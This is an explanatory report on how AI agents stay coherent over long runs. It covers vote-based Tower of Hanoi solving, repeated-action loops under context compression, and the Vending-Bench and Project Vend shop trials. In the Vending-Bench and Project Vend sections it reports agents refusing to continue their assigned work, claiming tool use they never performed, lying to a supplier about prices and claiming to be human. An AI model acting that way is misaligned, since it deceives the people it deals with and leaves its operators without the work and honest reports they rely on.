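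P(right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a run of s moves, the chance of no mistakes is

P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p is 99%, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and a lead of three votes gives the wrong answer about once in 970,000 moves. Over 1,048,575 moves, that means slightly more than one expected mistake and a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

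| Lead required | Perfect run if a call is 99% accurate | Perfect run if a call is 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The model's actual error rate was around one in 1,000, and Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three.

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At 99% accuracy, requiring one more vote of lead allows a run about 99 times as long with the same reliability. In LeCun's formula, by contrast, the chance of success falls exponentially with length. The results differ because voting removes most errors before the next move builds on them.

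The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls in total. The shortest response in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote at least 800 million tokens. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds, since few moves needed more. According to Meyerson and colleagues, choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Thinking models with a higher price per token than the models in their comparison would have cost more even with no errors and only one call per move.

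Asking for more moves per call would have cost far more, because votes are useful only if several calls agree on the entire sequence of moves. Meyerson's cost formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, calls of 100 moves would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and calls of 1,000 moves by about 23,000.

### When every vote makes the same mistake

The formula assumes errors are independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

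To reduce these shared errors, the harness discarded any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misjudged which moves were legal, found three when under the procedure there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Discarding these responses barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

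Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes, and about half of them must have been wrong. In the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one. These responses also disagreed about the resulting position, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

If the same wrong answer is more likely than the right one, taking more votes makes the right answer less likely to win. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time at some move and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Requiring a lead of three votes would give the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would give it less than 2% of the time.

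Pushkin and Abbé found moves like this in the checkers puzzle, in which n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Asking for one move per call, even with voting, stopped working reliably beyond 11 checkers a side, or 143 moves. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate never exceeded about 8% on any move. The million-move result therefore depended on the puzzle having few hard moves.

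Pushkin and Abbé's solution was to give the model more context. When calls returned different answers, the harness prompted the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discarded forecasts that contradicted moves already made and took a vote among the rest. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves.

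A correct first move made GPT-5.2 especially reliable on the rest of the eight moves, which is the reverse of self-conditioning. At larger sizes, GPT-5.2 also did better when it wrote as many moves as it could before restarting than when it made one move per call. Removing all history protects a model from its old mistakes but also discards correct work that could have helped.

### Which work can be cut up

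At five seconds per move, a person would need about two months without a break to solve the 20-disk puzzle. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, and by similar reasoning this run is closer to a five-second task done a million times than to a two-month task. Each move depends on earlier ones only through the current position and the last move, so another model could have taken over halfway knowing only those two things.

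The result shows that a fallible model with frozen weights can be part of a system that completes over a million dependent steps. It is weak evidence about whether a model can stay coherent in one long context, because the model never had to do that in this harness. In-context learning during the run did not contribute either, since the last call contained no more experience than the first.

To use the method on other tasks, someone has to define the steps, and each call has to pass on everything that later steps need. The right answer has to be the most likely one at every step. Software also has to detect when two answers agree, which is easy for moves but harder for code or prose, where two good answers rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, though it would also make mistakes.

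Checking 100,000 invoices against a written policy might meet these conditions. If the policy's rules are as exact as Hanoi's, an ordinary program can do the job faster, which Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge is true of the puzzle. The method is probably most useful where each step is small but requires reading ordinary language.

Debugging a complex system is a much worse fit, because nobody knows in advance which details of earlier attempts a later call will need. A summary passed from call to call could leave out those details, as can happen in context compaction.

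Later tests have not gone far beyond puzzles and arithmetic. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) again uses the Tower of Hanoi. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini decide how to split up multiplication problems and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model therefore didn't need a person to divide the problems, but multiplication has a well-known procedure and answers that are easy to check.

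## Agents that repeat actions

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, each call to the model received only the current position and the last move. Most agents work from a much fuller record of what they have done, but they still often repeat actions needlessly.

AgentBench, a 2023 collection of test environments for agents, found that agents exceeded their step limits mainly because they repeated earlier content, according to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026). MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems, includes step repetition as a failure type. In a November 2026 study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues gave that label to 33 of 95 runs (35%). The runs had 2.9 labels on average, so repetition didn't necessarily cause those 33 to fail.

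### What counts as a loop

Labels like these depend on someone's judgement about whether an agent is stuck. Chen and colleagues use a definition that a short program can apply. Let a_t be the tool call at step t and o_t its result. Step t is a looping action if, for some earlier step i,

a_t = a_i and o_t = o_i

Differences in spacing or in the order of a call's arguments don't matter, but the results have to match exactly. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

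A single wasted call is enough for a run to count toward the loop rate, even if the run succeeds, so a high loop rate doesn't mean that most runs got stuck permanently. By contrast, OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

The main tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent must count clusters of online servers on a grid. Qwen3-8B searched for the next unvisited server and got the coordinates 3,0. It repeated the search twice and got the same result each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later, so the search could move on to others.

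Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on 300 such tasks when its full history was in the context. The runs averaged about 12 tool calls and lasted at most 30 turns, so an agent can start repeating actions long before it reaches hundreds of steps.

### What compression adds

The loop rate nearly doubled, to 57.3%, when the harness compressed the history. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise the rest. The loop rate was 51.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 64.7% with a limit of 2,048. These limits are far below the context windows of current coding agents, but they let researchers study compression on short tasks.

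Compression mostly increased exact repetition. Looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions, while near-duplicates, such as the same tool with slightly different arguments, became less common. The summary prompt included an instruction to preserve executed actions and their results, but the extra loops still repeated calls that the summary had replaced.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the missing record was the cause by taking 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act after a compression. They prepared two versions of the history at each point, one with the most recent completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

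This is partly reassuring. In this experiment, the model was much less likely to repeat an action when its context included a record of it, whereas the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found might lead one to expect more repetition. The model was using information about its own run, which an agent must do to benefit at all from learning in context.

An agent may compress its history many times during a long run. Min, Wu and colleagues found in August 2026 that repeated compression makes agents repeat more of their exploration, and they reduced the effect by improving the compression prompt, as Chen and colleagues report. For example, an agent that has forgotten which files it searched may search them again, and the results fill the context and trigger the next compression sooner.

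### Loops with the record still in the context

With the full history in context, 29.0% of runs still looped, and missing information can't explain those loops. Even with compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context. A larger context window would therefore remove only some of the loops.

This result is compatible with the 3.3% in the deletion experiment, because that figure covers one recent call at one moment, while an agent has many chances to repeat many calls during a run. If each action had an independent 6.6% chance of being a repeat, about 57% of 12-step runs would contain a loop. About half that many did, so the repeats cluster in certain runs. Under compression, the Qwen3-8B runs that contained any loops had 6.5 on average.

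Repetition also became more common later in a run. With the full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. This increase may not reflect a loss of coherence, because a late step has more earlier calls to match and the runs that last that long are probably on harder tasks. A probe of 150 loops gives more direct evidence that the agent uses the record less as a run goes on. The agent repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken right after it first ran that call. At the point where it had actually looped, the rate was 16.5%, even with the full record present. This comparison exaggerates the change, because Chen and colleagues selected points where the agent had looped.

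Making the record more prominent didn't solve the problem. The loop rate was 57.3% with the ordinary summary, and between 52.0% and 62.7% with summaries that included a trace of executed calls, a warning about those calls or a ledger of tried actions. Most of these differences could be noise, since each alternative had a single run of 300 tasks. Making the model's choices more random raised the loop rate to 63.3%.

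An agent may know that it has run a search but not know what has to change before the search can return anything new. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain repetition this way in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. In one run they describe from the household tasks of ALFWorld, an agent repeats an invalid action and gets the same error until it runs out of steps. In another, the agent goes back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. In their account, the agent's picture of the environment no longer matches the environment's actual state. The server search fits this explanation because the agent needed to mark the server and had not.

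### Refusing the repeated call

Refusing to execute a call twice does not stop a model from proposing it again, which suggests that loops are more than wasted steps. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returns the earlier result and a warning instead of repeating the call. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already executed in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. These figures are higher than the loop rate because they include repeated calls that return new information, such as checking a value after changing it.

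With the blocker, looping actions reached the environment in only 5.7% of tasks. But the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%, and the agent generated about as many tokens as before. The agent was told that its call was a repeat but didn't come up with a better one.

Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its other runs. If executing repeated calls had caused most of that difference, blocking them should have helped, but it didn't. It seems more likely that the model loops on tasks it would have failed anyway.

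### Training on an agent's own loops

*DeLoop* uses the loops as training material. A program goes through a run, finds each looping action and pairs it with the next different action that isn't itself a loop. The model learns to prefer the second action to the first, given the history just before the loop. In the server example, the repeated search is the bad action and marking the server is the good one. Nobody has to label the data or supply correct answers, and 82.6% of the pairs came from runs that failed.

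The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀. For a history x, a preferred action y⁺ and a looping action y⁻, let

d = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

Training minimises −log σ(βd), where σ is the same function as in METR's curve. The parameter β, set to 0.05 here, controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the looping one.

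After training on 8,000 pairs and with no blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed an already executed call in 13.6% of tasks. The next table gives results under compression for the models that Chen and colleagues trained this way, each on its own loops.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
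| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

Part of the drop came from Qwen3-8B stopping sooner. It took 4.67 steps per task after training, down from 15.00. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, but it was no more likely to choose the recovery recorded in the original run. It submitted an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. In METR's transcripts, o1 likewise repeated itself less than GPT-4 and gave up more.

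Stopping early did not reduce the share of tasks Qwen3-8B solved. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% in 2.7 steps, while the original model solved the same share in 13.0 steps. Training cut looping actions from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps but kept more than half of the sensible repetition, with repeated calls that returned something new falling from 10.6% to 5.8%.

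The larger Qwen3 models gained about seven percentage points of success, recovering most of what they had lost to compression. Presumably they could choose better actions once they stopped repeating themselves. The loops were therefore an obstacle for these models, whereas in the smallest Qwen model they were a symptom of inability. Since the architecture stayed the same, at least this form of incoherence isn't built into autoregressive models.

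Task success improved less consistently elsewhere. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on loops from several environments looped less (40.9% instead of 73.7%), but its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### When tasks get longer

Long runs can also fail in ways other than repetition. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, from April 2026, uses a benchmark called HORIZON to test which failures appear as tasks get longer. The benchmark defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't add to the length.

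The tasks are lengthened in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one, so the agent must also keep track of them. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 36.3% of 3,132 runs across four domains.

| Domain | How success fell with length | Success across all lengths | Failures labelled as planning errors |
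|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Collapsed after very small extensions | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | Held up at a moderate level, then dropped | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Databases | Held up at a moderate level, then dropped | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | Dropped steeply from the first extension | 42.2% | 94.9% |

On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. Errors compounding at a constant rate per step can hardly explain this, because GPT-5-mini's longest tasks would need about 34 times as many steps as its shortest, and the scene has only three cubes.

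But these robot tasks are weak evidence about agents in a loop, because the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator executed any of it and so never saw a result it could respond to. In one plan, it tried to grasp a second cube with a hand that was still holding the first. The web and operating-system tests have a different weakness because they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes were lucky, so part of the later drop in performance would have happened even if the tasks had not been made longer.

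A language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven types and agreed well with a human expert on 40 test cases. The paper concludes that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but its totals are grouped by domain and model, so they can't confirm a trend with length. The totals do show a large difference between models. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, although one caption attributes the same figures to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In either pair, both models are autoregressive and have frozen weights, so those features alone can't explain the difference.

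In this scheme, repeating a failed action counts as "history error accumulation", which makes up only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none of the others. Yet the paper's examples include an agent that kept leaving a shop's order page for the video games section until it reached the limit of 60 steps. When each failure gets only one label, a loop can be counted as the planning error that started it. This may be why repetition seems almost absent here but common in the multi-agent runs.

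### Where the error begins

Wang and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the runs where they could measure this, the median mistake came 18% of the way through, and its visible result appeared about two thirds of a run later. In 37 of 88 runs, they placed the earliest mistake before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

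Of the 33 runs with repeated steps, 17 began with a wrong decision, 7 with something an agent had made up, and 6 with a result that an agent had misread or ignored. In these runs, the repetition came late in a chain of events, and stopping it wouldn't have corrected the belief behind it. Some systems had a coordinating agent that could detect loops and make a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the loop returned in another form.

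Going back to an earlier point in the run wouldn't always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

One example of such a chain comes from a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against repeated messages could have ended the run sooner, but the agent would still have needed to realize that it had asked the wrong person.

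When an agent loops until it reaches a limit, the repeated steps lengthen the run, so the original mistake falls at an earlier percentage of it. The early origins therefore don't prove that agents are most likely to go wrong near the start.

### Loops in the software

Sometimes the harness causes the repetition. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent programs that can keep calling a model or a tool without any effective limit. They searched 6,549 repositories using software they wrote to analyse source code without running it. The software flagged 74 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

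In bisheng, an open-source project, the code for one model provider keeps calling the model for as long as it requests tools. After each web search request, the code adds the exchange to the message history and sends the whole history back to the model. A command that appears to end this loop exits only an inner one. The loop has no limit on calls or time, so it ends only if the model stops requesting tools.

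This program runs forever only if the model keeps requesting searches, and each search could return something new. If each one did, the run would be endless but have no looping actions in the *DeLoop* sense. A model can also make the same call 29 times in a sound harness with a limit of 30 turns. Hou and colleagues exclude lack of progress that can't be inferred from the code, so their count doesn't overlap much with the loops in CodeGym. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which is a minimum because the manual review checked only the cases the tool found.

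A limit on turns or spending fixes the software fault, but it only cuts a model's loop short. To tell the two apart, a developer needs a record of both what the model requested and what the harness executed. In one HORIZON run, the model requested a shopping site's homepage, and the test software sent it to a local address that returned an error. The environment caused the error, but the model repeated the request twice after reading it.

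Harness faults can also distort failure statistics. A model provider's content filter ended 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, one of the multi-agent systems in the collection that Wang and colleagues used. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator.

### From small models to frontier systems

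Most of the *DeLoop* experiments used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues also measured loop rates for three of Google's proprietary Gemini models on the same 300 CodeGym tasks.

| Model | Loop rate with full history | Loop rate with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
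| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The basic finding still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the table, repeated a call without gaining anything in about a fifth of its runs with the full history. Larger models were not reliably better in that condition. The second column is harder to compare, because the Gemini harness summarised the history at 1,400 tokens instead of 4,096, and many Gemini runs ended before reaching that limit. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's history was summarised, its loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

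Loops may not be equally serious in all models. A strong model that repeats one search and then moves on counts the same as a weak one that repeats it until its budget runs out. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, a wider gap than Qwen3-8B's. Loops could do more harm to a capable model, as the gains from training the larger Qwen models suggest, or Gemini could loop mainly on the few tasks that are too hard for it. The blocker test helped separate these explanations, but only for Qwen3-8B.

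CodeGym loop rates also poorly predict loop rates on other tasks. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of the questions in a web research benchmark and in 96.5% of runs in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The benchmarks detect repetition somewhat differently, but the gap between these rates is much wider than the gap between models in the table. For a frontier coding agent with a large context window, the loop rate may depend more on the tools and their feedback than on the size of the model.

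## A simulated vending business run over millions of tokens

The CodeGym runs in the loop experiments averaged about 12 tool calls. Backlund and Petersson (2025) had tested agents over far longer runs in *Vending-Bench*, where agents managed a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. They chose a business with easy tasks, such as ordering drinks or changing a price, so that failures would mostly come from losing coherence over time.

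### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with 12 slots. It can search the web, email suppliers, and check its bank balance and storage room. It has to instruct a second agent, which stands in for a person or a robot, to do physical work such as stocking the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning.

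OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using data about real wholesalers. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

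The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable collection of notes, none with a stated size limit. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. Most of those tokens are presumably text the model rereads at every call, since about 830 calls with a full window would use 25 million tokens. The messages in a run include reminders from the harness and probably tool results, so a full run may contain around a thousand actions.

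### Good averages and bad runs

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
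| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet had the highest average, but it sold nothing in its worst run and ended with more than it started with in only three of its five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. In its best run, it tracked stock and average sales per product, and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never noticed. Sonnet had to learn this from its own sales, so the run is an example of useful in-context learning.

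The worst-run column makes some breakdowns look milder than they were. Sonnet's $476 is its starting money minus 12 daily fees. When an agent breaks down early and stops using its tools, simulated time stops too, so it is charged no more fees and keeps most of its money. The human comparison is rough because the person got through only 67 simulated days. They earned about $5 a day, while o3-mini earned about $4 a day over its longer runs.

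### A delivery that had not arrived

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Backlund and Petersson traced that run's breakdown and most of the others to the same small mistake about deliveries.

1. The agent ordered stock and received an email with an expected delivery date.
2. It assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. They were still on their way, so the second agent reported errors.
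3. The model concluded that the system had failed. It also got a rule wrong, believing that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees.
4. By message 190, it was searching for emergency contacts. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing.
5. The $2 fee continued to leave its account. The model took this for a crime and, at message 359, addressed a report to the FBI.
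6. When the harness reminded it to continue, it refused, on the grounds that "the business is dead". It was still doing nothing when the run ended at message 1,076.

The agent could have recovered by checking the storage room later. It still had $476, enough for 238 more daily fees. But once it believed the business had closed, it took even the ordinary daily fee as evidence of a crime. Its own alarmed emails were in its context, so self-conditioning may have made things worse, though nobody tested this by changing the history.

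o3-mini's worst run also began with goods that were still in transit. Later, the model wrote that it was using a tool without actually calling one, and continued like this for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover from a breakdown. It declared the business a failure at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old delivery email, realised that the goods had arrived, and started selling.

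One misleading date in an email caused many of the failures, so the results partly reflect a quirk of the simulation. A clearer email might have raised the scores without making any model more coherent. But the models also rarely recovered from false beliefs, and a clearer email would not have fixed that.

### Did the full window cause the breakdowns?

If growing input caused the decline in performance, agents should fail while their context windows are filling. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its context window filled. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, so the researchers concluded that growing input could not be the sole explanation.

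Nine averages are too few to establish much more. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but took 111 days to fill its window. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because a model that does little each day fills its window later and spreads its run over more days.

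The gaps between the dates are more informative. Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro typically stopped selling before the harness had removed anything from their context, so lost text is unlikely to be the main cause of their failures. Sonnet's 51-day delay is weaker evidence against memory loss, because old text keeps dropping out of a full window and the agent could lose an important fact on any later day.

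The derailed Sonnet run probably still had room in its context window when its problems began. At Sonnet's average pace, the window would fill after around 800 messages, and this run had problems by message 190.

Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with larger windows, which is consistent with models generally using long contexts less accurately. It used its note-taking tools about equally often with each window. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one. In these runs, models often failed to use information they had or could easily have looked up, so more storage alone would probably not have helped much.

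### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test, runs for a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Suppliers may now overcharge, use bait-and-switch tactics or go out of business. Deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the final bank balance and excludes unsold stock, so results can't be compared directly with those of the first version.

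A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs reports an average output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. That would be at least 10,000 tokens per message, so the figure may include text the model rereads. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the context limit is 69,000 tokens.

The next table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and the three newest models had six runs each.

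| Model | Average final balance | Spread on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

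The leaderboard doesn't list how many runs reached the end of the year, but the spreads give a good indication. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the standard deviation would be at least 56% of the average balance, and the standard error at least 25%. The largest spread among the top ten models is 19%, so none of them could have had a run that ended in bankruptcy, whichever measure the leaderboard uses. Grok 4.3, by contrast, averaged $35, so it lost nearly all its starting money.

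### Staying in business and making money

Avoiding bankruptcy is a low standard because the daily fee is so small. An agent that did nothing could pay it for 250 days, and one that made $230 early on could do nothing for the rest of the year and still reach the end. Avoiding bankruptcy therefore doesn't establish that a model stayed coherent.

Steady activity is better evidence of coherence. In 2025, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs now finds that the top models tend to use their tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. They can also draw on their earlier dealings. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying about a fifth less than the prices it had actually agreed with another supplier. This lie required the model to have its own records available and to use them for a plan.

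These models also make factual mistakes without losing coherence. Andon Labs notes that they misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that the number was made up.

The top models also find good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. A model can do this badly without breaking down. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid $2.40 for a can of soda, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, which cites the company's documentation. A rising balance may therefore come from steadier work, better bargaining or more willingness to cheat. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

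The models could also make much better decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The published results don't show a person earning this much over a full run, so the estimate is less certain than the models' scores.

### When a newer model did worse

Coherence can still weaken without a dramatic collapse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a Claude model, did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

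The company suspects memory was part of the problem. At its maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as at "High". This filled the context faster, so the harness compacted the history more than twice as often. The model did much better at "High", though still worse than Opus 4.7.

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, offers another explanation, that Anthropic removed business training from the model for the sake of honesty. This could help explain why the model did worse than Opus 4.7 at both settings, but it can't by itself explain the difference between the settings, because both use the same weights. The amount of reasoning may also affect decisions in ways other than through compaction, so to isolate the effect of compaction, researchers would have to keep the effort at maximum and enlarge the context window.

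Frequent compaction may have hurt Opus 4.8, but it isn't a general explanation for low scores. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5, the next Claude model the company tested, scored well below Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, and reducing its reasoning made little difference.

### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the job with real goods and customers. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Willison's *Project Vend* lists the model's tools, which included notes, web search, control over prices and the messaging service Slack for talking to customers.

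In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model ran a shop that lost money. The model claimed for a time to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The claim to be human was a breakdown in coherence because it contradicted a basic fact about the model's situation. Selling the cubes at a loss was a bad business decision, which a model could make while keeping perfect track of its stock and cash. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a shop.

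The shop was profitable by the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The Decoder credits better software and more bureaucracy, and reports that the shopkeeper was still open to manipulation and made legal errors. Anthropic had changed the models, the tools and the procedures, so we can't attribute the profit to better coherence alone.

In a related trial at the Wall Street Journal that month, one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. The agent running the kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. The kiosk went bankrupt after reporters systematically manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, a formula determines what customers buy, so they can't manipulate the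 agent.

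## Learning unfamiliar games: Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

The agents in Vending-Bench already knew from training roughly how a shop works. In an unfamiliar game, a player has to find out the rules by acting and then remember them. Pokémon takes thousands of actions, but people have described it in great detail online. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games that were invented for the benchmark and come without instructions.

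### How Claude and Gemini played Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, the player explores towns and mazes, trains a team of creatures and wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders. The games end with a cave called Victory Road, followed by a series of battles.

In early 2025, Anthropic livestreamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. A playthrough produces far more text than Claude's context window of 200,000 tokens can hold, so the harness summarised the conversation whenever it passed a set number of turns. Claude could also save notes to files, such as one about the town it was in, and load them when needed.

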